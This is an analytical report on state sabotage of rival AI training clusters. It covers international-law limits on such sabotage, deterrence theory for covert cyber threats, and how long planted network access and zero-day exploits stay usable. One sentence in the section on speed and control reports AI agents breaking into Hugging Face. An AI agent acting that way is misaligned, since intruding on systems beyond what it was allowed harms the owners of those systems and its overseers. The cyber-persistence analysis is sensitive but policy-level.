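A state that hacks into a rival's training cluster and pauses it for two weeks has probably not used force, but it may still have broken international law and owe compensation. Covert sabotage raises difficulties with all three conditions that CCDCOE's *Note on the structure of articles* gives for holding a state responsible: the act is attributable to the state, it breaches one of the state's obligations, and no recognised excuse applies.

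### Sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's right to govern its own territory without interference from other states. Most governments that have published a view treat it as a rule that a cyber operation can break. Norway calls it "a primary rule of international law", as CCDCOE records, and the Czech Republic describes respect for it as an independent obligation. Britain instead sees sovereignty as a principle behind other rules, so violating it has political consequences but no legal ones. A paper from ESIL, the European Society of International Law, calls Britain the "arch sceptic". *Mapping the Position* counts 27 states that have stated individual positions, plus the 55 members of the African Union, which issued a joint one.

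The dispute matters because few operations are serious enough to break any other rule. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace Lex Lata Vel Non* says that the vast majority of hostile cyber operations by states involve only sovereignty. If Britain is right, many of these operations are lawful, and the article suggests that hesitant governments want to remain free to conduct them.

Governments that accept the rule disagree about what breaks it. France holds that any unauthorised entry into its systems does, and Iran takes a similar position, according to CCDCOE. On that view, a saboteur breaks the law on entering the system, before interfering with the training run. The Tallinn Manual's test depends instead on the effects on the target's territory and on whether the operation interferes with the work of government.

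Judged by its effects, disabling a cluster is a borderline violation of sovereignty. CCDCOE calls it controversial whether even the long, reversible blackout in its power-grid scenario violated sovereignty. One argument that it did is that the government had to send generators and emergency crews, which left it less free to run its own affairs. Nobody needs emergency help when a training run stops, so this argument applies only if the cluster was doing important public work. In its statement on the Cyber Policy Portal, Israel considers it unclear whether operations in foreign networks for purposes such as national defence violate sovereignty at all. Chatham House, a London think tank, found China's position on such lesser operations unclear too.

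### Coercive intervention

Britain accepts a narrower rule, the ban on intervention. An operation breaks it by coercing a state on a matter that state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The UK government's examples are changing an election result, destabilising a financial system and targeting essential medical services.

States are normally free to decide whether to build advanced AI, so using a cyber operation to pause another state's computing cluster and make its government give up its AI programme looks like unlawful intervention. Attempted coercion is enough for a violation, even if the government does not give in. But a state that has signed a treaty limiting AI training is no longer free to exceed the limit, so it would have a weak complaint about interference with a training run that did.

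Covert sabotage is much harder to classify as coercion than open sabotage backed by a demand, because a government that blames a software fault for a delay feels no pressure to change its policy. Once it learned the truth, it could argue that the saboteur had deprived it of the decision, but whether that counts as coercion is unsettled.

Chatham House argues that Britain and the majority are closer than they seem, because the same operation will often break both the rule on sovereignty and the rule against intervention. That may be less true of AI sabotage. Secretly pausing a commercial cluster could violate sovereignty as France understands it without amounting to intervention, in which case Britain would see no breach.

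### Pausing an illegal training run

A state injured by another's breach of international law may respond with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid, are called retorsion and do not require a prior breach. The usual statement of the conditions for countermeasures is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Brazil doubts that all the articles on countermeasures reflect settled law, but many governments rely on them.

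*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Suppose a treaty with this limit is in force, and State A exceeds it on a government cluster. State B, another party to the treaty, secretly pauses the run for two weeks, leaving the chips and checkpoints intact.

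| Condition | Does the pause meet it? | What secrecy changes |
|---|---|---|
| State A has already broken an obligation owed to State B | Yes, if State B has its facts right | State A cannot correct a mistake |
| The aim is to restore compliance | Arguably, since the illegal run stops | State A does not know what would end the pause |
| The response is proportionate | Probably, if only the illegal run stops | Outsiders cannot check |
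| The effects are reversible where possible | Mostly, though lost time does not come back | State A may distrust the cluster and keep it off for longer |
| There is no use of force | Probably, since nothing breaks | Little |
| State B first calls on State A to comply | Only if it did so separately | Little, since the call need not mention hacking |
| State B gives notice and offers to negotiate | No | Notice would help State A lock the hackers out |
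| The measure ends once State A complies | Only if State B stops interfering | State A cannot tell whether it has |

The condition on purpose is harder to meet than it looks, because the International Law Commission describes countermeasures as "a form of inducement, not punishment", and a pause that State A mistakes for a glitch gives it no reason to change its conduct. State B could argue that the pause itself stops the breach while it lasts. Some governments accept that reasoning in other cases. The Netherlands, quoted in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, gives the example of shutting down networks that another state is using for a cyberattack. Stopping a training run goes further, because the run is not itself an attack on State B, but the argument is reasonable if State B has also told State A to stop.

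Whether a response is proportionate depends on the importance of the principle at stake as well as the financial harm. When France refused to let an American airline switch aircraft in London, the United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles. A tribunal accepted the suspension because an important principle was at stake, although it probably cost the French side more than the refusal had cost the American side. In 1997, the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had gone too far by diverting the Danube after Hungary broke a treaty by abandoning its share of the work on a joint dam project. The diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. Breaking a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe would justify a fairly strong response, but shutting down a whole cluster that also served hospitals would still be hard to defend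 if State B could have paused only the illegal run.

The excuse also applies only against State A. If State B gets into State A's systems by corrupting software from a supplier in another country, and this breaches an obligation State B owes that country, State A's violation does not excuse the breach. Customers abroad who only lose a service are in a weaker position, because the law allows some indirect effects.

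### Calls, notice and secret preparation

The Commission's text requires State B to call on State A to comply, and then to announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. An exception for "urgent countermeasures" lets it skip the announcement and the offer, but State B must still call on State A to comply. The Commission wrote the exception with cases like bank deposits in mind, where a warned state could move its money before anyone froze it.

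Governments have since taken different views of how far the exception extends. The United States, France, the Netherlands and Italy allow states to skip notice in urgent cases. Norway also allows this when notice might reveal sensitive methods or keep the measure from working. Israel sees no absolute duty to give notice, and Britain says that even the call to comply may be unnecessary when a response depends on covert cyber capabilities. State B's secrecy is therefore easiest to defend under the British view and harder to defend where urgency is the only accepted reason for skipping notice.

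If each of 100,000 chips performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the cluster reaches the permitted total of 10²⁴ in about seven hours. The draft treaty gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and in five days the cluster could do 17 times the permitted amount. That gives State B a good reason to act before the five days are up, but not to skip the complaint altogether. A countermeasure does not release State B from the treaty's procedure for settling disputes.

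Preparation is probably the weakest part of State B's case. Its hackers may have needed months to get in, and State A may have broken no rule during that time. Austria says that planting "logic bombs" in foreign networks before any legal breach has occurred cannot be justified under the law of state responsibility. Germany allows reconnaissance to explore possible countermeasures, but only if the reconnaissance itself meets the conditions for a countermeasure. The pause could therefore be lawful even if the break-in that made it possible was not.

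States could agree on different rules among themselves. Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let parties take "Protective Actions" as a last resort against projects to build superintelligence, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military action. The acting state would have to explain its action publicly at the start or as soon as security permits, the other parties would promise not to retaliate, and an executive council would review the action. The article also covers action against states that have not joined, although a treaty cannot take away the rights of states outside it.

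### No treaty, or a private cluster

If no treaty restricts State A's AI development, State B cannot justify sabotage as a countermeasure. Countermeasures must respond to a prior breach of international law, and training a powerful model is not a breach merely because other states fear it. State B could still impose export controls or use other forms of retorsion, which are unfriendly but lawful acts.

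State B may not be able to rely on another country's treaty rights either. Estonia holds that states not directly injured may take countermeasures to support one that is. France rejects this, and Canada finds too little state practice to conclude that it is lawful. An arms-control treaty avoids much of this problem because each party limits itself on the understanding that the others will too, so a serious breach arguably injures them all.

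If a private company runs the cluster instead, the company's conduct counts as State A's only if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or exercises governmental powers. The same is generally true of a state-owned company. A carefully written treaty would address this by requiring each government to stop companies on its territory from exceeding the limit, so that State A would be in breach for letting the run continue. Denmark, at least, does not rule out countermeasures that act on a private party in such a case. The call to comply is useful here because State A may not know about the run and could order the company to stop it.

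Without a treaty, State B might argue that every state has a duty to prevent serious harm to others from its territory. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* treats this duty, known as due diligence, as binding in cyberspace, but Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada describe it as a voluntary norm. Even a binding duty would help State B only if the company's training run violated State B's rights, and a run may be worrying without violating them.

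### The plea of necessity

Necessity is the one excuse that would not depend on wrongdoing by State A. It covers an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state or of the international community, and a state that helped cause the danger cannot invoke necessity.

In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The case seems to offer some support for sabotaging a rival's AI project to avert a danger to everyone, but the oil was already leaking, and the target was a wreck rather than a government project.

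A danger that has not yet appeared is harder to prove. In the Danube case, Hungary said it had abandoned the dams to avoid environmental harm. The court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but rejected Hungary's plea. It also held that the state making the plea is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. The International Law Commission allows some scientific uncertainty if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. That would be an enormous risk, but a lawyer for the target would say the forecast is about AI in general and proves little about a particular training run.

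State B would also struggle to meet the "only way" condition, because it must rule out lawful alternatives even if they cost more or are less convenient. If State B has been racing to build the same technology, it has arguably contributed to the danger. That would be a problem for the United States or China, which are among the few states able to carry out the sabotage. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, and a state that successfully pleads it may still have to pay for the damage. The plea might cover sabotage that causes a brief pause in an extreme emergency, but it is a poor basis for a standing policy.

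### Blaming the right state

State B has to show that State A is responsible for the illegal run, and State A has to show that State B is responsible for the sabotage. A state is responsible for its own agencies, including officials who exceed their orders while acting in an official capacity. It can also be responsible for private hackers it controls, but how much control is required is disputed. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operations and held that funding and general dependence were not enough. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test of overall control, though the Commission points out that the tribunal was deciding a different question. A government that equips hackers but lets them choose their targets might therefore be responsible only for its own support.

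There is no agreed standard for how much proof a state needs before acting. International tribunals tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence", according to CCDCOE, while Canada speaks of "reasonable grounds" and the Czech Republic of "sufficient certainty". Neither country thinks a state has to publish court-quality evidence before acting, and Israel's statement on the Cyber Policy Portal leaves disclosure entirely to the state concerned. Countermeasures are unavailable when it is unclear whether an act was unlawful and which state was behind it, and the US Defense Department's top lawyer said in 2020 that this is often unclear in the time available.

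A state that acts on a mistake does so at its own risk, even in good faith. If State A's run turns out to have been within the limit, State B has no excuse for the pause. If the pause broke a rule, State A can demand that State B stop, restore what it can, pay for the remaining loss and, if that is not enough, apologise. At the $4.8 million a day assumed earlier for a cluster of 100,000 chips, two weeks of lost computing would cost about $67 million. If State B refuses, State A may take countermeasures of its own.

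To bring a claim, State A would first have to discover the sabotage and prove who did it. On the British view, the claim might still fail if the pause was not coercive enough to be intervention. A state that has only been publicly accused, not sabotaged, probably has no comparable claim. Norway advises governments that are unsure about attribution to prefer retorsion, because it is lawful even if they blame the wrong state.

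## Theories of coercion and the problem of deniable threats

A government can use sabotage to stop a rival's AI project, or it can threaten sabotage so that the rival stops the project itself. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by force from coercion, which means making the other side give it up for fear of being hurt. Secrecy helps a government use force but tends to make coercion harder. This is a problem for MAIM and the Threat of Sabotage regime, which both rely heavily on the fear of attacks that may never take place.

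Stuxnet was brute force in Schelling's sense. Its operators made no demand that Iran could have met to make them stop, and they wanted Iran to blame its own machines. The operation would have succeeded if it reduced the number of working centrifuges, whatever Iran's leaders believed. A deterrent has to change what leaders expect, preferably before they start the project. Even a perfect repeat of Stuxnet against a training cluster would show only that a state can delay a rival's project, not that it can dissuade the rival from pursuing one.

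### What a threat needs

A coercive threat needs a clear demand, a sender the target can identify, harm the target believes will follow if it refuses, and some assurance that the harm will stop if it complies. Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, are sceptical of how well cyber operations can coerce. Jason Healey (2026), in *The Case for Cyber Pressure Against Venezuela*, summarises their view that targets can patch a weakness once they know of it, that the effects are uncertain, and that hacking lacks the coercive power of violence. Healey, who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, thinks attackers can sometimes get round these limits.

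A failure that looks like an accident carries no demand. The attacker could state the demand separately, for instance in a treaty limiting training runs, but the size of the demand also matters. Healey thinks cyberattacks might push Venezuela to pay compensation or release political prisoners, but would never make it hold free elections. He compares this to ransomware, which gets money out of companies without changing their basic strategy. Even with ransomware, the share of victims who pay has fallen from 85 percent to 23 percent. Letting in inspectors or postponing one training run might count as a small demand, but giving up a bid for superintelligence is an enormous one, at least for leaders who agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that their survival depends on the outcome.

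The political scientist Erik Gartzke writes in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that "coercion requires attribution." The victim of an anonymous attack does not know whom to concede to, and a demand could come from someone who had no part in the attack. Victims can sometimes guess the attacker from the circumstances. In December 2025, a cyberattack reportedly halted oil deliveries by PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, a week after American forces had seized a tanker. PDVSA blamed Washington, though RUSI notes that independent researchers have not confirmed this. A leading AI developer would have several plausible suspects, so a state trying to coerce it could not count on the developer to guess correctly.

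Gartzke argues that damage gives little leverage if the target can repair it quickly. Giving in does not recover past losses, so they should hardly affect the target's next decision unless it expects more of them. This seriously weakens threats to crash a training run, because clusters recover from crashes in minutes. Months of hidden corruption would do far more damage, but it would not put pressure on leaders until they noticed it.

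Healey replies that recovery is often slow, since only two percent of breached companies recover fully in under 50 days. However, his case rests partly on Venezuela's weak defences, which one index ranks 107th in the world. A better objection to Gartzke is that he assumes temporary damage leaves the balance of power unchanged, but in a fast AI race even a short delay might lose a country the lead.

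Assurance gets less attention than attribution but may be harder to provide. If the attacker promises to remove its malware once the target complies, the target cannot easily check that it has done so and has good reason to doubt it. RUSI points out that lasting access to Venezuelan networks would be worth more to Washington than a single blackout, because American agencies could keep watching the Venezuelan government. The same would be true of access to a rival's AI laboratory. A government that expects sabotage whether or not it complies has little reason to comply.

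### The commitment problem

Gartzke imagines a state that has found a way to shut down another country's mobile phone networks. The other government may suspect a bluff if the state offers no proof, but proof would show it where to look for the weakness. Gartzke calls such capabilities "use and lose", and he and Jon Lindsay have since written about this as the cyber commitment problem. By contrast, other countries knew about stealth aircraft by the late 1980s but were slow to develop countermeasures, so the United States could threaten to use them without making them much less useful.

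In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) compare secret weapons to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet announced it. They also describe a real case from the 1960s, when the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this quiet, fearing that the Soviets would make their submarines harder to find. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the tracking ability they had lost.

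States do sometimes reveal such secrets. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the same two scholars conclude that states are more likely to do so when they could duplicate the capability and when the rival may be unable to counter it. Access to a training cluster seems to meet neither condition, because a way in may be hard to replace and the developer can change its software or take machines offline. A state with several independent ways in would lose less by revealing one, though it would still have to guess how long the others would keep working.

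Deception offers a partial solution, because a state may be able to show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth in the 1980s by feeding the Soviets false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth. Much of this account comes from a man who helped design the deception, so he may give it too much credit.

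An attacker could try something similar by sending a developer a page of the developer's own confidential training records. That would prove that someone had got in without showing how, but it would show only that the intruder could read files, as any successful spy can. The developer might also pause its cluster for a search, in which case the warning itself would cause some delay, at least until the developer got used to such messages.

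Gartzke notes that a state may be tempted to strike without warning if a warning would ruin the weapon. A government with one good route into a rival's cluster would have a reason to use it quietly before the rival closed it. Such sabotage might well slow the project, but it would be prevention rather than coercion, because the rival's leaders would have no threat to respond to.

### Signals that a rival can recognise

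States can make threats in secret. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) used declassified records to study secret Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. Each superpower noticed the other's secret military aid and drew conclusions about its resolve. The aid was a credible signal because it used up resources, risked a stronger enemy response, and could get leaders into trouble at home. Carson and Yarhi-Milo suggest that states might communicate in a similar way through covert cyberattacks.

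Lindsey O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds Carson and Yarhi-Milo's case persuasive but asks why a rival would not take covert action as a sign of weakness. It costs less than open intervention and carries less risk, so a leader who chooses it may be planning to back down if anyone finds out. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only six open ones. She says that in many of the covert cases, Washington thought an invasion was more likely to work but did not care enough to launch one. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that rivals ignore open options that a leader could not realistically have used, and compare covert action with diplomacy or doing nothing. That answer suits AI sabotage between nuclear powers fairly well, since neither could bomb the other without serious risk.

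A more basic limit of the comparison with military aid is that sabotage can go unnoticed. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski 2016) distinguishes clandestine operations, which conceal the act, from covert ones, which conceal the sponsor. Soldiers in Angola could see that the other side had new weapons, even if no government admitted to sending them. A fault planted in a training run to look like an accident is clandestine as well as covert, so the developer learns nothing about anyone's resolve. An attacker that wants to send a message has to let the victim discover the sabotage.

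The attacker could also claim the operation afterwards. Poznansky and Perkoski expect attackers to do this mainly when they want the victim to change its behaviour, since claiming a past attack makes threats of future ones more believable. A public claim builds a reputation with everyone, while a private one, such as a signature in the code or a quiet message, lets the victim give in without looking weak. *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, a UConn Today article on their later study, reports Perkoski's view that it may take 30 or 40 years to learn what states are really doing to one another's networks. This secrecy makes private claims hard to study, since outsiders cannot tell whether a victim does not know who attacked it or is pretending not to.

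American officials have at times been surprisingly open about cyber operations, as with their hints about the Caracas blackout. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) describes how they told newspapers about plans to target senior Russian leaders if Moscow interfered in the 2020 election. Such a public threat puts pressure on the government to follow through, because it loses credibility if it does nothing. The government also gives up deniability before the operation begins, and a sufficiently specific threat of force may itself be unlawful.

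Private knowledge on both sides can help keep a conflict small. In *Secret Wars*, Austin Carson shows that rival powers often knew about each other's secret operations and helped hide them, as when Soviet and American pilots fought each other in the Korean War. According to Lawfare's review of the book, they did so to keep wars from growing. A government that privately learned who had sabotaged its AI project might likewise prefer to say nothing, slow the project down and avoid public pressure to retaliate. This is probably the best argument for combining sabotage with coercion, but it holds only if the attacker identifies itself to the victim. Carson also raises a drawback in an interview with E-International Relations, which is that a state may intervene more often if it trusts its rival to keep quiet.

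Blackmail is the main exception to the rule about identity. The hackers who broke into Sony called themselves the Guardians of Peace and demanded that the company not release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. They got part of what they wanted, although North Korea, the main suspect, denied involvement. Sony knew that the hackers had its emails and financial records, and that patching its systems would not undo the theft. Someone who had stolen an AI developer's secrets could make a similar threat. But a thief can always keep a copy, which makes the assurance problem worse. A state that feared the model would also hardly want to publish its weights.

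### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) gives a different reason to doubt such threats. Hackers want to act quickly, cause severe or widespread effects, and control both the target and the consequences. He argues that improving one of these tends to weaken the other two. Working faster leaves less time to study the target, which leads to mistakes. Affecting more systems makes discovery more likely, and controlling the effects takes time and usually means hitting fewer targets.

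He tested this on five Russian operations in Ukraine, where he expected the constraints to be weakest because the attackers were skilled and knew the country well. The table gives his figures for four of them.

| Operation | Time from start to finish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disruption neutralised within 20 hours; no effect on the vote |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | Disruption neutralised within 6 hours |
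| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Disruption neutralised within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting loss of data; widespread unintended harm |

The quick operations fit his argument well. In 2014 the hackers missed a security measure, and NotPetya got out of control. The 2016 attack fits less well, because the hackers took the longest and achieved the least. They were attempting something harder, so the case may only mean that taking more time doesn't guarantee success. Sandworm also carried out four of the five operations, and one group is a narrow basis for a general theory.

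Timothy Neslony, a US Air Force officer with 20 years in cyber operations, argues in *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is* (2026) that the trade-off between speed, intensity and control is avoidable, and blames it on how the United States built its cyber force. He says that a few dozen operators who write their own tools already achieve all three, and that AI agents could bring their methods to everyone else by doing the reconnaissance and choosing the tools. But his examples are mostly urgent jobs such as locating a hostage, and he accepts that attacks on hardened targets like Natanz can take months or years. AI agents may well make hackers faster, but they do not necessarily give them more control, as OpenAI found when its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

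A threat against an AI project needs all three qualities to an unusual degree. The attacker has to be ready when the rival crosses the limit, do enough harm to matter, and avoid harming hospitals and other bystanders. It can do the slow work in advance, but must then keep its access hidden for as long as the threat is supposed to last. In a reply to Healey, Maschmeyer (2022) writes that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. By that standard, stopping a rival's superintelligence project is close to the worst use for them, because the goal is both important and urgent.

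### When the threat is large enough

A simple calculation shows how these problems combine. Let *G* be what a government expects to gain by continuing its project instead of stopping, *L* what it would lose if sabotage succeeded, and *p* the chance it gives to successful sabotage. The threat deters if

*p* × *L* > *G*.

A threat of sabotage coerces a government only to the extent that the government believes the attacker can carry it out, whether or not the attacker can.

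Suppose *G* is $2 billion, and each day of delay costs the government $50 million in computing and lost lead. Both figures are invented, but the delays of 27 and 67 days come from the earlier examples of hidden corruption. A 27-day delay would cost $1.35 billion, so the government would continue even if it were certain to be sabotaged. A 67-day delay would cost $3.35 billion, so the government would stop if it put the chance of sabotage above about 60 percent. If the attacker could wreck equipment that took a year to replace, the loss would be $18.25 billion, and an 11 percent chance would be enough to make the government stop.

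The chance *p* depends on how likely the government thinks it is that its rival has access and would use it, and on how likely the attack would then be to succeed. Deniability keeps the first probability low. Proof of access raises it but may make the attack less likely to succeed, because the developer starts closing security gaps.

| Situation | Rival has access and would use it | Attack succeeds if tried | Delay | Expected loss | Deterred? |
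|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours only | 50% | 80% | 67 days | $1.34 billion | No |
| Access proved, developer fixes the weakness | 95% | 30% | 67 days | $0.95 billion | No |
| Effect shown, method still secret | 90% | 70% | 67 days | $2.11 billion | Barely |
| The same, with a shorter delay | 90% | 70% | 27 days | $0.85 billion | No |
| Three shorter attacks, developer learns nothing | 90% | 70% each | 27 days each | $2.55 billion | Yes |

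With these numbers, proving the capability makes the threat weaker than leaving it a rumour. Showing the effect while hiding the method works better, which is why deception matters so much to Green and Long's argument. Repeated attacks can make up for short delays, as Healey suggests, but only if the later attacks still work. If the developer's repairs halved the chance of success after each attempt, three attacks would have an expected cost of $1.49 billion, and the government would continue.

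The inequality assumes that a government won't be sabotaged if it stops. If the government expects some risk of sabotage even then, *p* must be the amount by which stopping reduces that risk. In the third row, the overall chance of successful sabotage is 63 percent. If the government thought it would still face a 20 percent chance of an equally costly attack on its permitted projects after complying, stopping would reduce the risk by only 43 percentage points. The expected loss it could avoid would fall to $1.44 billion, and the threat would fail.

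A threat of sabotage that might have kept a government from starting a project could fail when the project is nearly complete, which is when rivals would fear the project most. Suppose a finished project would be worth $10 billion and cost $8 billion, and that sabotage would end it for good. Before spending anything, the government stands to gain a net $2 billion, so a chance of sabotage above 20 percent is enough to deter it. Once it has spent $7 billion, it needs only $1 billion more to finish and stands to gain $9 billion by continuing, so only a chance above 90 percent would stop it.

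## How long cyber weapons and planted access stay usable

A government that breaks into a rival's training cluster this year may have lost that access by the time it wants to use it. The chance of successful sabotage in the deterrence calculation above therefore shrinks over time unless the attacker keeps replacing the access it loses. This matters for MAIM, whose threats must remain believable for years.

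### Why cyber weapons expire

Stored missiles age, but a cyber weapon can stop working when the target installs a software update. Max Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyber weapons can do harm only for a short time, which makes them different from other weapons in both degree and kind. He says a cyber weapon's lifespan depends on the flaw it exploits, the attacker's access to the target, the payload (the code that does the damage), and characteristics of the attacker and defender.

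Any one of these parts can fail while the others still work. A software maker may patch the flaw. The target may replace the machine the attacker entered, or find and remove the intruder. A payload can also become useless without anyone discovering it, as fast16's did on any computer running Windows 7 or later.

Using a cyber weapon shortens its life but may not end it at once. Hall and Rowe's *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* notes that the victim must first detect the attack, find the flaw it exploited, take the code apart to learn how to recognise it, and then write and install a patch. Some victims take a long time to patch. G5 Cyber Security's *Zero-Day Facts of Life Revealed in RAND Study* adds that a flaw can stay useful long after a patch exists if manufacturers don't pass the patch on to users. Attackers can also revise old code, as the hackers who targeted Ukraine's power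 grid did in 2022.

Smeets thinks the short life of cyber weapons benefits great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing weapons that expire. He also suggests that it may explain why states deploy cyber weapons less than spying tools. A spy can learn something from access every day, but a saboteur gets little from it while waiting and may lose it before using it.

### How long flaws last

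The best-known measurements come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It examines zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no time to fix. The study measures how long these flaws stay secret and how often somebody else finds the same ones, using data on more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a research group the study calls BUSBY, some of whose members had worked for governments, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

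On average, a flaw and its exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, lasted 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). After finding a flaw, hackers took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit, according to Federal Times.

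G5 Cyber Security also reports the study's finding that other people discover only 5.7 percent of a stockpile of flaws within a year. This is hard to reconcile with the lifetimes, because if a quarter of flaws are gone after 1.51 years, about 17 percent are lost each year, three times as many. Part of the difference may be that flaws are also lost in other ways, such as when a software maker accidentally removes one while rewriting the code.

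Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that the study measures how often flaws become public. A rival intelligence agency that found the same flaw would probably keep it secret. Motherboard reported that over half of the flaws were still secret when the study came out, while Federal Times reported 40 percent. The data also stop in 2016, long before AI systems became good at finding flaws. An intruder can also lose access to a particular network years before anyone fixes the flaw it used to get in.

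### Faster attacks and faster repairs

AI is making lost access easier to replace. Microsoft described an AI-assisted break-in at an internet provider that took only a few hours, with many steps happening at once (Geller, 2026, *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*). Microsoft also found seven other attacks that probably used AI, on targets including governments and railways. The attacks targeted computers running Linux, which most AI clusters also use. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that is using AI to expand its stock of malware. If defenders learn to recognise one of its tools, the group can switch to another.

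AI also helps defenders. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The contest is only a rough guide to real repairs, and AI has since improved a lot for both attackers and defenders. AI can also expose code that has stayed hidden for years, as it did when researchers used it to work out what fast16 was for.

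After a weakness is found, somebody still has to install the patch. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) makes this point about an American programme that looks for weaknesses in water systems. The country has 50,000 community water systems, most of them serving fewer than 10,000 people, and many lack the staff to fix what the programme finds. A leading AI developer has the money and engineers to install patches, and it can update thousands of similar machines together. AI will therefore probably shorten the life of access to a training cluster more than to a small utility.

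There may be a dangerous period before that happens, when attackers find old flaws faster than developers can fix them. Developers also keep writing new code, which introduces new flaws.

### Three years of access to a changing cluster

RAND's average of 6.9 years for the life of a zero-day exploit is longer than most AI developers keep the same chips or training software. Developers may also train their next model in a different building, which may make access to the old cluster useless. Access through a supplier's software or through staff accounts could carry over from one cluster to the next. Developers change cooling and power controls less often than chips, but those controls stay behind when the project moves. Access through a supplier probably lasts longest, but it is also the most likely to spread harm to other companies.

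Suppose an attacker has the same chance *q* of losing a route into the cluster each year. The chance that the route still works after three years is (1 − *q*)³. With *k* routes that fail independently, the chance that at least one still works is

1 − [1 − (1 − *q*)³]ᵏ.

The first two loss rates in the table come from the RAND figures, and the other two are guesses for a target that changes often.

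| Yearly chance of losing a route | One route still works after three years | At least one of two works | At least one of three works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 84% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 17% | 57% | 82% | 92% |
| 40% | 22% | 39% | 52% |
| 70% | 3% | 5% | 8% |

Extra routes help most when they are independent. If the three routes in the 40 percent row also faced a 20 percent chance each year that a single event, such as a move to new hardware or a thorough search, would close them all, the chance that at least one survives three years would fall from 52 to 27 percent. Adding more routes could not raise it above 51 percent, which is the chance that no such event happens in three years.

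The table also leaves out the payload. If a single route and its payload each have a 40 percent chance of failing in any given year, the chance that both still work after three years is about 5 percent.

An attacker that replaces lost access can do much better. If access lasts 12 months on average and takes six months to replace, the attacker is ready about two-thirds of the time. If AI halved both periods, that proportion would stay the same, but the attacker would have to break in twice as often and risk getting caught each time. If better defence cut the life of access to three months but replacement still took six, the attacker would be ready only a third of the time. AI's effect on readiness therefore depends on whether it speeds up attackers or defenders more. Attackers may also be unsure how ready they are, because testing a hidden implant means contacting it, which the defender might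 notice.

### Access planted in advance

States try to plant access in peacetime, which is called pre-positioning, so that they don't have to break in at the last minute. According to an essay from CIRSD, a think tank, an attacker who isn't already inside cannot start a sophisticated attack within hours or days, except against the worst-defended targets. Microsoft's case of the internet provider suggests that AI may be changing this for ordinary companies, but an attack on a guarded cluster would still need a payload tailored to it.

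The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. The United States and its allies disclosed its campaign in May 2023, after Microsoft found the group targeting American infrastructure such as telecommunications networks (AllSides, *US disrupts Chinese hacking campaign targeting critical infrastructure, officials say*, 2024). In early 2024, the US government and its intelligence partners said the group wanted to be able to disrupt or destroy critical services in a crisis or war (Lonergan and Poznansky, *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, 2025). The Washington Times (2026) describes the aim more narrowly, as slowing American mobilisation if China invades Taiwan.

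As far as is publicly known, Volt Typhoon has not used its access to break anything, so its purpose has to be inferred. American agencies inferred it partly from the choice of victims, because many of the networks held little that a spy would want.

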